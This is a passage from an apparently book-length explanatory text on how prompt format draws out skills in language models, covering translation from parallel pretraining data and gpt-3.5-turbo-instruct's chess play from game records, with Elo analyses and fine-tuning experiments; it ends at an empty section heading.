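Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found that the result depends on the size of the model. They tested three families of models on 16 classification datasets. One family was the original GPT-3 models, for which they too list Babbage at 1.3 billion parameters and Curie at 6.7 billion. When the examples in a prompt have random answers, a model can only use them to recognise a familiar task. To isolate learning, they removed all description of the task and replaced the answers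 with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for each prompt. "Positive" might be 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next, so the model had to work out what each label meant from the examples.

Recognition hardly improved with model size or more examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about ten points better than guessing after eight examples with random answers. Learning the code improved with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did as well on the code as it did with ordinary, correct answers. Progress was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

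So "mostly locating" describes small models and short prompts better than large models with many examples. But the distinction isn't clean. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might decode the symbols by mapping them back to concepts it already has, which would be an advanced form of recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that models in which they compete more strongly make poorer use of examples.

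For recent chat models, examples often add little beyond format. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on school mathematics. Their prompt asked for the final answer in a box, but common scoring software took the last number in the output. This lowered zero-shot scores, while prompts with examples led the models to finish in the format the software expected. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, zero-shot prompts matched or beat prompts with eight examples for most of the recent models. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still gained from examples, so the scoring error doesn't account for every earlier few-shot result.

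### Accidental translation pairs in the training text

Task location requires that GPT-3 learned to translate during training. Its developers did not deliberately train it on translations, and 93% of its training text by word count was English. It probably learned from ordinary documents that happen to contain a sentence and its translation. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for such documents in the training text of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter base model from Google.

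The researchers divided the text into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, used software to find those that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, and then searched these for sentences with matching meanings. About 1.4% of the pieces were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated pair. In total, they found more than 30 million pairs. Many bilingual pieces contained no translation. In a sample of 100 that mixed English and French, 24 had unrelated text in the two languages that happened to be on the same web page.

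To check the quality of the pairs, Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary translation system from scratch on 3.3 million French-English pairs from the set. It scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset. PaLM's training data therefore contained enough good pairs to learn French translation in the conventional way.

Some of the translation pairs in PaLM's training data had labels. Briakou and colleagues searched for short labels ending in a colon, and the most common type was the English name of the language, as in "French:". The simple colon prompt therefore imitates documents that exist, though they are rare. The search found about 4,300 labels of four types among the 30 million pairs, and most pairs had no fixed layout. PaLM can't have learned to translate from the labelled pairs alone.

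Another type of label gives the language's name in that language, such as "Français:". The table compares PaLM's scores with both types of label, averaged over all 44 languages. Scores for translation out of English are in chrF, which measures overlap in short runs of characters, and scores for translation into English are in BLEU, so scores in the two directions can't be compared.

| Labels | Examples | Out of English (chrF) | Output in right language | Into English (BLEU) | Output in right language |
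|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English names | 0 | 31.1 | 69.1% | 33.0 | 99.4% |
| Native names | 0 | 45.0 | 97.2% | 31.3 | 99.0% |
| English names | 5 | 50.3 | 99.9% | 37.0 | 99.7% |
| Native names | 5 | 50.3 | 99.9% | 37.0 | 99.6% |

Changing the labels raised PaLM's zero-shot score for translating out of English by 14 points, mostly by getting the model to write in the right language. With five examples, the choice of label no longer mattered. Task location predicts both results.

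The scores for translation into English fit less well. PaLM wrote English more than 99% of the time without examples, yet five examples still added four points. Some zero-shot outputs may have been English text that wasn't a translation, or may have continued past the translation, but the examples may also have improved translation quality. For translation out of English, prompts with only native labels came within 2.1 points of five-example prompts for French, German, Spanish and Italian. The gap was up to 5.1 points for the languages with the least training text, so examples seem to help more when the model was trained on less text in a language.

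Briakou and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the translated pairs. For those four languages, removing the pairs cut a one-billion-parameter model's zero-shot score for translation into English from 12.5 to 5.1. With five examples in the prompt, the score fell from 14.8 to 8.9. An eight-billion-parameter model lost only two or three points. Larger models may learn translation from weaker hints, but both sizes trained on the same amount of text, and the larger one probably needed more.

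A stricter filter had a large effect in a more recent experiment. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish. Removing every document that mixed the two languages, about 2% of the total, lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Putting back only the documents with translations, such as thesis abstracts, dictionaries and Airbnb listings, raised the score to 20.2. Documents that switched between languages without translating were five times as common, but putting back only those raised it to just 12.4.

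All of these scores come from prompts with five solved examples. The examples did not make up for the lack of translations in the training text, which supports Reynolds and McDonell's view. The models trained without mixed documents still often kept the main point of a sentence but lost details. For example, one German translation of "The students should receive a grant immediately" left out "immediately".

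Researchers have since begun to supply such text on purpose. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) describes joining each document to its translation in the first stage of training and separating them in the second. This improved both translation and general language understanding over standard training of the same length. Because the first stage includes many documents followed by their translations, a completion-style translation prompt should work particularly well with a base model trained this way.

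### Switching the task on without examples

Researchers can now test task location more directly by changing a model's internal activity. They record the activations that solved examples produce and add them while the model reads a prompt with no examples. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), this raised translation accuracy from 8.6% to 62.1%, compared with 43.3% for one real example in the prompt and 60.8% for two. The starting score was low because the zero-shot prompt contained only the word "Example", the input and an arrow. The added activations didn't contain the translation of the word being tested, so the model still had to supply it from what it had learned in training.

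In similar work, *Translation Heads* (2026) traced translation in Gemma-3-12B-PT, a base model from Google, to a small share of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Some of these heads carry the target language, and others carry the instruction to preserve the sentence's meaning. Supplying both sets with their average activity from few-shot prompts made the model translate without instructions or examples. Disabling 1% of the language heads left it unable to write in the target language. A model can therefore fail to locate the translation task by missing either the target language or the instruction to preserve meaning, and checking the output's language detects only the first failure.

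*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that written instructions and examples can lead a model to different representations of the same task. Activations extracted from either kind of prompt improved zero-shot accuracy, and combining the two sets worked better than using either alone. The two kinds of prompt relied on mostly different attention heads, with only a few of the most important ones in common. A base model could therefore respond well to examples of a task and poorly to a request for it.

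## Chess matches played by a completion model given game records

Scoring a chess game doesn't require a reference sentence or a choice of where to cut off the output, as scoring a translation does, because the rules determine who wins. Players record games in a standard text format, Portable Game Notation (PGN), so an unfinished record is an obvious completion-style prompt. In September 2023, users found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess well when given such a record, while GPT-4, a generally more capable chat model, played badly.

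The usual measure of chess strength is the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, a player rated R should on average score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R)/400))

against a given opponent. A player rated 200 points higher should therefore score about 76%. Only differences enter the formula, so a rating means little without knowing who the opponents were and how they got their own ratings.

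### From illegal moves to 1800 Elo

Videos of ChatGPT making illegal moves were popular in early 2023. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, the researcher Mathieu Acher (2023) recalls that he had also seen GPT-3 propose many illegal moves, and that in the summer of 2023 he watched GPT-4 lose to Chessman Elite, a beginner-level chess computer from the 1990s. Some users got better play from ChatGPT by sending it the full list of moves at every turn. They estimated its strength at 1000 to 1400 Elo, though its play often broke down later in the game.

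Grant Slatton tried to build a GPT-4 bot that would play at about 1000 Elo, and reported that it "totally failed". He gave GPT-4 long instructions and descriptions of the board and asked it to reason step by step, but it still lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. Another user replied that he should instead keep the prompt close to a bare list of moves.

On 18 September 2023, Slatton (2023) posted that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had just released, played at around 1800 Elo. This time his prompt imitated the record of a grandmaster game. The model easily beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 4, which he put at 1700, and lost respectably at level 5, which he put at 2000. It never tried an illegal move in his games. When it blundered, it could still predict the Stockfish move that would punish the blunder. This makes sense for a model that has learned to continue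 game records, since those records include both players' moves.

Slatton concluded that chat tuning caused the earlier failures and that "the pure completion model succeeds". But he changed the model and the prompt together, so his games alone can't show which change mattered. He also entered Stockfish's moves by hand, which limited how many games he could play.

Adam Karvonen automated the matches, and Slatton shared the results. The model played 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and 99.7% of its roughly 8,000 moves were legal. The longest game lasted 147 moves. Rauno writes in *Rauno's Shortform* that many of GPT-4's losses to the model came from illegal moves, so the result reflects the rule that an illegal move forfeits the game as well as how well GPT-4 played. Carlini also lost to the new model but could not get GPT-4 to play a full legal game.

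### How a program runs the game

Acher wanted to know whether these results would hold up over hundreds of games. His prompt began with a PGN header, shortened here:

```
[White "Carlsen, Magnus"]
[Black "Nepomniachtchi, Ian"]
[Result "1-0"]
[WhiteElo "2885"]
...
[BlackElo "2812"]

1.
```

The header describes a world championship game between two grandmasters, and "1-0" means that White won. The "1." at the end introduces White's first move. Acher's program sends this text to the model and asks for five or six tokens, about enough for one move. If the model writes "e4" (a pawn moves to the square e4), the program adds it to the record. Stockfish then chooses a reply, say "e5", and the program sends the model a longer record ending in "1. e4 e5 2." This continues until the game ends or the model writes something that isn't a legal move.

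The model receives only the moves, with no diagram or list of pieces, so it has to infer where each piece stands, much as a person does when playing blindfolded.

The same prompt didn't work with chat models. GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo tended to respond with explanations, or with moves that the program couldn't read. Acher therefore gave them a system message saying they were top grandmasters playing a serious game in PGN notation, followed by one message for each move. In his example of this format, user messages contain all the moves, including the model's own. Chat models are rarely given conversations with no assistant messages, so this may not have been a good test of what GPT-4 could do.

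### What ended the games

Acher ran 573 games with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which played 401 as White and 172 as Black. Of these, 439 were ordinary games against Stockfish. At full strength, Stockfish is far better than any human, so he lowered its skill to estimated ratings of roughly 1300 to 2000.

In 70 of the 439 games (16%), the model produced something that was not a legal move. Those 70 outputs were only 0.3% of the about 23,000 moves it made across all the games. The percentage of games is much higher because the model made around 50 moves per game, and one illegal move was enough for a game to be counted.

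Acher lists all 70 outputs, and very few of them are mistakes about how the pieces move:

| Output | Games |
|---|---|
| A result, "1-0" or "1-" | 53 |
| A promotion that doesn't name the new piece, such as "gxh8=" | 6 |
| The opening of a written comment, such as "{The" | 5 |
| A move that the position did not allow | 6 |

The comments show that the model was continuing a document. Published game records often contain notes in curly brackets, and the model began one that mentioned Leko, a Hungarian grandmaster.

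In all but one of the games that ended with "1-0", the model was playing Black, so it was writing that it had lost. Acher had Stockfish analyse 48 of the final positions. White had a forced checkmate in 19 and a large advantage in another 25, and four were unclear. Human players resign in lost positions like these, and when Black resigns, the game record ends with "1-0". Acher thinks the output was an accident of text completion but that the model's evaluation of the position was accurate.

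His header probably encouraged this, because it gave the result as "1-0" from the start, as did the alternative he tried. Whenever the model played Black, it was completing the record of a game that Black had lost. This may have led it to resign sooner, and perhaps even to play worse. A header with "0-1" would have tested this.

The choice of rule mattered much more against an opponent that moved at random. The model won 44 and drew one of the 45 games in which all its moves were legal, for a score of 98.9%. Another 16 games ended in illegal outputs, of which 13 were incomplete promotions and three were comments. If all 16 count as losses, the score falls to 73%, although none involved moving a piece in a way that the rules of chess forbid. Incomplete promotions came up more often because pawns are more likely to reach the far side of the board against such a weak opponent.

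### Working out the rating

To turn these results into a rating, Acher used the method of the International Chess Federation, FIDE. A player's performance rating is

performance rating = average rating of opponents + dp

where dp depends on the player's percentage score. The table in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023) gives a dp of 0 for a score of 50%, −87 for 38% and −133 for 32%.

The model scored 142 points against Stockfish. Leaving out the 70 games with illegal outputs, this is 142 out of 369, or 38.48%. Acher's published rating of 1743 implies that the opponents' average was 1830:

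1830 − 87 = 1743

If the 70 games count as losses, the model still has 142 points but now from 439 games, or 32.35%. The average opponent is almost unchanged:

1829 − 133 = 1696

The rule about illegal outputs therefore changes the rating by 47 points. The higher figure overstates the model's strength, because most of the games it leaves out were games the model was losing when it wrote "1-0". The lower figure slightly understates it, because a program could have repaired the promotions and ignored the comments. If the model had gone on to win all 11 of those games, it would have scored 153 out of 439, or 34.9%, and its rating would have been about 1719. A fair figure is therefore between 1696 and 1719.

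When only legal games were counted, the model's rating was higher as Black (1809) than as White (1725), even though White has the advantage of moving first. When every game was counted, its rating was lower as Black (1671) than as White (1715). The order changed because 59 of the 70 illegal outputs came when the model was playing Black, so leaving those games out removed many of its losses as Black.

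Acher's overall estimate of the model's rating was 1750, plus or minus 50, for games in which it always chose its most likely token. With 439 games, chance alone could move the rating by about 35 points in either direction. The opponents' ratings are less certain because they came from estimates posted in an online discussion among Stockfish's developers and users, which Acher warns were calibrated for a particular version of the engine.

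### Temperature, headers and strange positions

Temperature controls how often a program picks less likely tokens. At 0, it always picks the most likely one. Acher ran about 101 of the Stockfish games at 0.8 and the rest at 0. Counting all games, the rating was 1742 at temperature 0 and 1519 at 0.8. A chess position often has only one or two good moves, so occasionally picking the third or fourth choice can easily lose a game.

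There were 29 illegal outputs in the 101 games at 0.8 (29%) and 41 in the other 338 (12%). Acher describes the effect as small, but the difference looks large and is unlikely to be chance. It could partly reflect a different mix of White and Black games.

He also tried a second header, with a tournament in Rennes, the players "MVL, Magnus" and "Ivanchuk, Ian", and lower ratings of 2737 and 2612. The model's rating over 99 games was 1752, practically the same as before. It produced illegal outputs in 19% of games, compared with 9% for the original header at the same temperature. But 16 of the 19 illegal outputs were "1-0", so the model may simply have played Black more often in these games.

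Acher concluded that there is no magic header. This is right about the players' names, but both headers describe a game between grandmasters, so the comparison doesn't test whether a header for two beginners would make the model play like a beginner. Early on, he also tried more direct prompts, beginning with words like "You play a chess game", and found them less effective, but he gives no figures.

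Some critics suspected that the model was reciting games from its training data. To test whether it could follow the rules in unfamiliar positions, Acher started 73 games with ten random moves before letting the model and Stockfish take over. Only two games had illegal moves. He didn't calculate a rating, because random moves usually leave one side with a clear advantage. The test shows that the model could follow the rules in positions almost certainly absent from its training data, but not whether it played as well in them as in familiar ones.

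### The other three models

Acher ran the same kind of match with two chat models and with text-davinci-003, an older completion model. The table covers only the games against Stockfish.

| Model | Prompt | Games | Games with an illegal output | Elo, legal games | Elo, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Game record | 439 | 70 (16%) | 1743 | 1696 |
| GPT-4 | Chat messages | 94 | 30 (32%) | 1371 | 1305 |
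| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat messages | 30 | 28 (93%) | – | – |
| text-davinci-003 | Game record | 52 | 51 (98%) | – | – |

By the Elo formula, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's 391-point lead means it should score about 90% against GPT-4. GPT-4's rating is less precise because it is based on only 4.5 points from 94 games. One more win would have raised its rating on legal games by about 39 points.

The two models' illegal outputs also differed in kind. Almost all of GPT-4's were ordinary-looking moves that the position didn't allow. It made one about every 160 moves, compared with about one every 3,800 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Acher's program also helped GPT-4 by completing its promotions automatically, which it did not do for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

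GPT-4 still won or drew all 59 of its legal games against the random opponent, scoring 99%. It produced illegal output in 26 other games, and in eight of those it wrote only a move number, such as "12…". These eight look like formatting errors, so the prompt may have kept GPT-4 from winning some games. Willison (2024) reports that in late 2024 the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o, a later chat model, to play nearly as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, mainly by changing the prompt.

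Acher overstated his results when he called them the first solid evidence that training for chat makes GPT models worse at a well-defined task. GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct were tuned differently, but they also had different base models, received different prompts, and probably saw different amounts of chess in training (OpenAI had not disclosed the amounts). Acher himself mentions the training data and the prompt as possible explanations. A better test would compare the same base model before and after chat tuning.

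The results for text-davinci-003 are the clearest evidence that the completion format alone does not account for good play. Like gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, it was a completion model tuned to follow instructions, and it received the same kind of game record. Yet it made illegal moves in 72 of 73 games, including all 21 against the random opponent; the exception was a 16-move loss to Stockfish. Its games lasted 12 moves on average, and its illegal moves were correctly written but impossible on the board. It evidently treated the document as a chess game and tried to continue it, so it had a high attempt rate despite low ability, in the terms used for translation.

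A game record therefore brings out chess skill only in a model that already has it. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct must have gained that skill during training, while text-davinci-003 did not.

### Where language models stand in late 2026

Chat models have improved a great deal since then, especially reasoning models, which write out a long analysis before they answer. It is hard to say how much they have improved, because each research group uses its own rating scale and rules.

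| Source | Ratings | What fixes the scale | What the model gets each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Chess* (December 2025) | o3, low effort: 758 | Chess.com estimates for an engine | Board and legal moves if it asks for them, but no earlier moves |
| *Game Arena* (September 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro: 1325; o3: 1009; GPT-5.2: 933 | The weakest model, set to 0 | Current position and all earlier moves |
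| *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 2201; GPT-5.6 Sol: 2071; GPT-5.6 Luna: 1822 | Lichess ratings of engines | Current and earlier positions |

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested both how well models play and how well they follow instructions. For each move, the model started a new conversation and chose among three actions: look at the board, list the legal moves or make a move. It lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid action, or if it took ten conversational turns without moving. Before facing an engine, each model played 30 games as Black against an opponent that moved at random. Chat models without special reasoning training won an average of 0.7% of these games, and 71.9% of the games ended because the model failed to follow instructions. Two years earlier, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had won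 most of its games against a random opponent, even with every incomplete promotion counted as a loss.

Much of this weakness depended on the set-up. The reasoning model o4-mini, at low effort, scored 73.3% against the random opponent under the standard rules. It scored 96.7% when the prompt included the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to choose a move.

The strongest model they rated, OpenAI's o3 at low effort, reached 758. This is on a scale where the average Chess.com user has about 611. The rating comes from games against several levels of an engine called Dragon 1, whose makers estimate that the lowest level plays at 250 and that each further level adds 125. Kolasani and colleagues did not average the opponents' ratings, as Acher had. They looked for the rating R at which the model's expected points, summed over all its games, equal the points it actually won:

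Σ (Sᵢ − Eᵢ(R)) = 0

Here Sᵢ is the result of game i and Eᵢ(R) is the score that the Elo formula predicts. When opponents vary widely in strength, this method is more accurate than averaging their ratings, which pulls the estimate towards the middle. They then added 35 points because the model always played Black. The fit isn't perfect. Against the level rated 750, o3 scored 71.9%, which on its own would imply a rating above 900.

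In *Game Arena*, a report on a competition platform run by Google's Kaggle, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had each pair of models play 40 games, half with each colour. The models got the full PGN record and the position in FEN, a one-line code for where every piece stands, but no list of legal moves. A model that made an illegal move was told only that the move was invalid, and it could try again up to three times before forfeiting the game. Acher's rule had allowed no second attempt, so a model that occasionally made an illegal move would do better in *Game Arena*.

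The ratings are relative to the other models, with the weakest set to 0. The 1009 for o3 means that it rated 1009 points above the weakest model, and adding an even weaker one would change that number. o3's rating can't be compared with the 758 from *LLM Chess* or with a human rating.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) report the highest recent ratings for general models in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They gave the models the position in FEN, asked for a detailed analysis and a best move, and set reasoning effort to high. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, on a scale tied to Lichess, an online chess site where the median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730. Their own model, QUEEN, reached 2697, but it contains a neural network from a chess engine, so its rating is weak evidence of what general language models can do.

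Games with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15 each, so each model played only 32 games, four against each of eight engines. Applying the error formula from *LLM Chess* to GPT-5.6 Sol's rating and opponents gives a margin of about 175 points either way, so Gemini's 130-point lead could be due to chance. The opponents were all rated 1978 or higher, so the scale is unreliable for weak players. For example, one small chess-trained model lost all 32 games and still received a rating of 514.

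Gemini 3.1 Pro also has a rating of 1149 on a benchmark called ChessBench. The figure is from an AI-written summary published by jonathan (2026) in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, so it should be treated with some caution, but a difference of more than 1,000 points for one model is a good reason not to compare ratings across tests. According to the same summary, the model forfeited up to 8.5% of its games through illegal moves.

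Even ratings from human players need converting between rating systems. Acher first thought that a rating of 1750 would put gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in the top 30% of blitz players on Lichess, but changed this to the top 15% after a reader pointed out that Lichess ratings tend to be higher than FIDE ones. For the same reason, the gap between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's 1750 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071 is probably smaller than it looks.

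The best current chat models are probably stronger than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and they no longer need a game record to play well. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, could analyse many lines of play in writing before each move, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had to produce its move in the next five or six tokens. A direct match would show which is stronger, but it is probably impossible now that the older model has been shut down.

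## Experiments on why chess notation worked

The matches did not show why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played so well from a game record when the chat models of 2023 played so badly in conversation. Slatton's explanation was that chat tuning had damaged a skill the base model had. The chat models may instead have kept the skill while the chat format hid it. A third possibility is that OpenAI had trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more or better chess games than other models.

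These explanations predict different results. If tuning damaged the skill, base models should play well, and no prompt should fully restore a chat model's play. If the format hides the skill, changing the prompt alone should greatly improve a chat model's play. If the training games matter most, a base model trained on few games should play badly even when prompted with a game record. More than one explanation can be true, since a model must have a skill before tuning can damage it or a format can hide it.

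### One chat model, two formats

Theodore Chapman directly tested the format in early 2024, as part of a training programme for AI safety researchers. He used the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo throughout and varied how the game was presented to it. He took existing games, stopped each at a random point from the third turn onwards, and asked the model for the next move at temperature 1. He measured how often the move was illegal and, for legal moves, how much worse the resulting position was than the one Stockfish's move would have produced.

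In the block format, a single user message contained the whole game so far, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4". In the alternating format, each move was a separate message, with the opponent's moves in user turns and the model's moves in assistant turns. The moves and their order were the same, so a person reading the alternating version would only have to skip a few lines after each move.

The alternating prompts led to more illegal moves and worse legal ones. Among all the prompts that nearly always produced something readable as a move, the illegal-move rate ranged from about 5% to a little over 25%. Chapman also gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a game record with a header, and its illegal-move rate was about 0.1% as White and 0.25% as Black.

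If errors are independent, a model that makes an illegal move 5% of the time will complete a 40-move game without one only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). With an error rate of 0.25% it will succeed 90% of the time, and with an error rate of 25% almost never.

Some small changes to the prompt also affected results within the block format. The system message described a chess tutor who suggests moves without commentary. Repeating that request at the end of the user's message greatly reduced illegal moves, while removing a request to play at 2000 Elo did almost nothing. Adding three sample outputs made the results much worse. This may be partly because one sample used incorrect notation, "aRxd3#" instead of "Raxd3#".

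The quality of the legal moves is the best evidence here against serious damage from tuning. With the best prompts, Chapman couldn't confidently distinguish the chat model's legal moves from those of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. This comparison leaves out the positions where the chat model made an illegal move, which were probably harder.

The comparison between the two models is less controlled than the one between formats. The record for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had a header that described a world championship match and listed the model's side as the winner, while the chat prompts had no header. The gap between 5% and 0.25% could therefore come from the tuning, the chat markers or the header.

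### Whether fine-tuning removes the difference

Chapman then fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo separately on each prompt. The method, best-of-N, has the model propose several moves for a position and trains it on the best one. If the model had a single chess skill that some prompts failed to bring out, a little training on any prompt should bring it out, and the results for the different prompts should converge.

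After fine-tuning, only the block prompts converged. Models trained on them made illegal moves at similar rates and mostly chose the same moves. Models trained on the alternating prompts formed a separate group that made more illegal moves. They agreed with the fine-tuned block models less often than the block prompts had agreed with each other before fine-tuning. Every fine-tuned model made illegal moves more often than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

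Chapman concluded that safety tests may underestimate what a model can do. Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model on a task and treat the result as the best it can do. If that result depends on the format they happened to choose, someone using a better format may get more out of the model.

Commenters on his post thought this went too far. Fine-tuning may fail because of too few examples, a bad learning rate or an unlucky run, and they asked how many examples and runs he had used. They also suspected that OpenAI's service adjusts only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, which could be too little to carry the skill over to a new format. One commenter argued that chess was a special case, because OpenAI had probably trained the model on a huge number of games in exactly this notation. These objections weaken the general claim about fine-tuning more than the finding about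 format, since the alternating prompts did worse before any fine-tuning.

There is also some contrary evidence in a tweet from an OpenAI employee, which a reader linked in the comments on Dynomight's blog. Dynomight read the tweet as showing that about 100 fine-tuning examples had raised the chat version of GPT-3.5 to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A hundred examples are too few to teach a model chess, so if this reading is right, the chat model must have kept nearly all of the skill. But this is one person's interpretation of a tweet, and Chapman's fine-tuning had no such effect. Both results could be correct if the method of fine-tuning matters as much as Chapman's critics thought.

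### Open base models and GPT-4o

Chat tuning is not the whole explanation for poor chess play, because ordinary base models also played badly in a November 2024 experiment. Dynomight had 13 language models play Stockfish at its lowest setting, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models*, every model got the same prompt, which told it to be a grandmaster and to choose its next move in standard notation.

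The other models included open base models and their chat versions. *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, a forum discussion of the test, points out that the difference between the base and chat versions was much smaller than the difference among OpenAI's models. The open base models lost because they chose bad moves. They couldn't have lost through illegal moves, because Dynomight's program ruled those out in advance. OpenAI's models got ten attempts at a legal move, after which the program picked one at random.

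One participant in the discussion objected that Dynomight had given the base models an instruction, which is a poor way to prompt them. The criticism is fair, and a bare game record might have raised their scores, though probably not to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. That model received the same prompt, but it was tuned to follow instructions, so the prompt suited it better.

Dynomight later got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises the two changes to the prompt that helped most: including three examples of a partial game with a valid next move, and having GPT-4o repeat the whole game before adding its move. Supplying a list of the legal moves made its play worse.

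Dynomight's three examples improved GPT-4o's performance, while Chapman's three sample outputs had worsened gpt-3.5-turbo's. Chapman's samples were moves with no games attached, so they showed only the format. Dynomight's examples paired a game with its continuation, much like the sentence pairs in a translation prompt.

According to Willison, repeating the game works by helping the model reconstruct the state of the board. Repetition also turns the chat prompt into something close to a completion-style prompt. By the time GPT-4o reaches its own move, it has just written out a long game record, and the next move is the natural continuation.

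GPT-4o's improvement shows that tuning hadn't destroyed its chess ability. Tuning could still have weakened it, because GPT-4o was a newer and generally more capable model whose base version might have played far better than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI has not released that base version, so outside researchers can't check.

### A base model and its own chat version

One such comparison used a smaller model, ChessGPT, which Feng and colleagues made by training an open base model with three billion parameters on chess games, puzzles, commentary and websites. They also made a chat version. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested both on 300 checkmate puzzles containing 600 positions in total. The prompt gave each position in FEN and ended with "Best move:".

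| | ChessGPT-Base | ChessGPT-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves, one attempt | 83.7% | 76.3% |
| Correct moves, one attempt | 27.9% | 21.3% |
| Correct moves, up to ten attempts | 58.7% | 38.0% |

The chat version was worse on every measure. The 6.6-point difference in correct moves on one attempt is probably too large to be chance. The 20-point difference with ten attempts may arise partly because the chat version's answers are less varied, since a model that repeats the same answer gains little from extra attempts. The prompt may also have suited the base version better, so some of the loss may come from the format rather than the tuning. These results are the best evidence in the chess experiments that tuning does some harm, but the harm is far too small to explain the difference between playing at 1700 Elo and failing to finish a game.

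### Which games the models had seen

OpenAI has said little about the chess in its training data. The main exception is an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper that used chess puzzles as one of its tests. According to the appendix, GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher. The researchers expected the models to do well on the puzzles before any fine-tuning because the models had seen so many games.

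This makes GPT-4's poor play in conversation harder to blame on its training data. It had seen good games in the same notation that worked for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and Acher still estimated its rating at about 1300 to 1370. Either gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct saw many more games, or the chat format and tuning made GPT-4 play worse. OpenAI has not said what gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on. The 1800 cut-off was a minimum rating for the players in GPT-4's data, and there is no reason to link it to Slatton's estimate that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at about 1800, since such a minimum doesn't determine how well a model plays.

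Another way to find out what a base model was trained on is to prompt it with only the marker that begins a new document and see what it writes. *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess*, a forum post, reports that chess games made up 4% of such samples from the base model davinci-002 and 1% of those from babbage-002. A model that has learned its training text well should produce each kind of document about as often as it occurred there, so both figures suggest that the training data included a lot of chess.

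The post warns that game records are short, so their share of the tokens is probably lower, and that OpenAI might have added chess in a later stage of training. The figures also differ more than they should if the two models were trained on the same mixture, so either their data differed or the method gives only a rough estimate.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether game records are enough to produce the skill, which the evidence above leaves open. He trained two small models from scratch on 16 million Lichess games. The models had 25 million and 50 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. They read the records one character at a time, with a vocabulary of 32 characters, and without being told the rules. The smaller model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Against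 the lowest level of Stockfish, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo, they scored 46% and 64%. By the Elo formula, the larger model played at about 1400.

Karvonen checked 100 of his models' games against the training data and found that every one was new by the tenth turn, so the models were not reciting games. They also had a standard GPT design, which makes it less likely that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct needed a special architecture, as Dynomight had considered. Training on better games may also help. Karvonen has reported that a model trained on Stockfish's games was rated 100 to 200 points higher than one trained on human games, but he tested the models against Stockfish, which may have favoured the Stockfish-trained model.

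PGN is not an especially good way to describe a chess position. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, trained two character-level models of the same size, one on PGN game records and the other on positions in FEN. The PGN model chose Stockfish's top move in 40% of positions, and the FEN model in over 60%. They suggest that the PGN model's task is harder because it must work out where the pieces are before choosing a move. A Llama language model they trained on FEN reached about 2630 Elo, roughly 500 points above the PGN model. They had the resources for only one training run per model, and the models also differed in some other ways, including how they processed the text.

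If FEN is easier to learn from, game records must have worked for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for another reason, most likely because its training text contained many game records and few positions in FEN. Carlini found that the model played well only when given the full text of a game. Puzzle databases supply only the final position, so to test the model on chess puzzles, he had to look up the game that each puzzle came from.

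### The players a record implies

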